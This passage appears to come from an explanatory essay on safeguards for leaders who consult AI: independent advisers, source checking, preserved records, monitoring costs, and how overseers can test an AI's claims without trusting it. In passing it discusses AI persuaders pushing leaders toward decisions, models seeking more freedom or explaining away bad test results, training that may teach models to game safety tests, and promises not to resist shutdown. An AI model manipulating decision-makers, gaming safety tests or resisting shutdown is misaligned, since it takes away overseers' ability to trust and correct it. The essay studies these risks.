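Independent human advisers weaken the first premise, because the AI no longer controls everything a leader hears. The advisers may also correct the AI's mistakes. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), the AI researcher Joanna Bryson argues that the more important a person's decisions are, the more they need a network of people who hold them to account. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader is using AI well.

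For hard questions, Bryson consults people from several academic backgrounds, and sometimes several independent AI models, preferably from different countries. She also advises checking the sources a chatbot names, because it may not have based its answer on them. A minister's staff could follow this advice with little effort by opening three of the documents cited in each important briefing.

In the best real example of a check working, officials found a chatbot's error in an intelligence report about a Chinese ship before American forces acted on it. One success can't show how often such checks work. Advisers are also much less useful if the minister's AI assistant provides their briefings. They should speak before the minister commits herself in public, since experienced Danish councillors became more biased when they had to justify an answer.

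Preserved records help people discover a bad decision and prevent the next one more than they help stop the original decision. If the White House keeps the records that House Democrats have requested, investigators would no longer have to rely on one unnamed official's account of what Grok told Trump. Anthropic found the April incident in July because it still had the transcripts. In the contractor case, the faulty setting had also switched off the logging of dangerous requests, so reviewers had to go back through the original conversations.

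A useful archive would include the conversation and whatever investigators need to ask the AI the same question again. It would be a valuable target for spies. Leaders who dislike being recorded might switch to a personal phone, which would leave investigators with less evidence than they have now.

### What the safeguards cost

Most of these measures take time or money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that adds such monitoring while its rivals don't will either train smaller models or spend more on the same ones. Delay can also be dangerous, for example if a minister needs to approve a defence against an attack already under way. Emergency exceptions are therefore reasonable, but they would give a persuader a strong reason to make every decision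 look like an emergency.

People may also make the less visible mistake of ignoring a sound argument. Some AI systems that ask for more freedom will be safe, and some of their explanations for bad test results will be correct. Overseers who disregarded everything from a biased source would hold back every safe AI and lose whatever those systems could have contributed, including to safety research.

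They would also miss useful criticism. Anthropic had Claude review the August risk report, and according to Mowshowitz, Claude raised the concern that training might be teaching models to do well on the company's safety tests without making them safer. This was an argument for more caution, and Claude had no obvious interest in making it.

Overseers can use an AI's arguments without trusting the AI, by treating each one as a claim to check. If a model says a worrying result came from a faulty test, people who haven't discussed it with the model can fix the test and run it again. If the model is safe and its explanation is true, this would delay it by a few days. Claims nobody can test, such as a promise never to resist being shut down, can't be checked this way, so some safe models will probably stay restricted longer than necessary.
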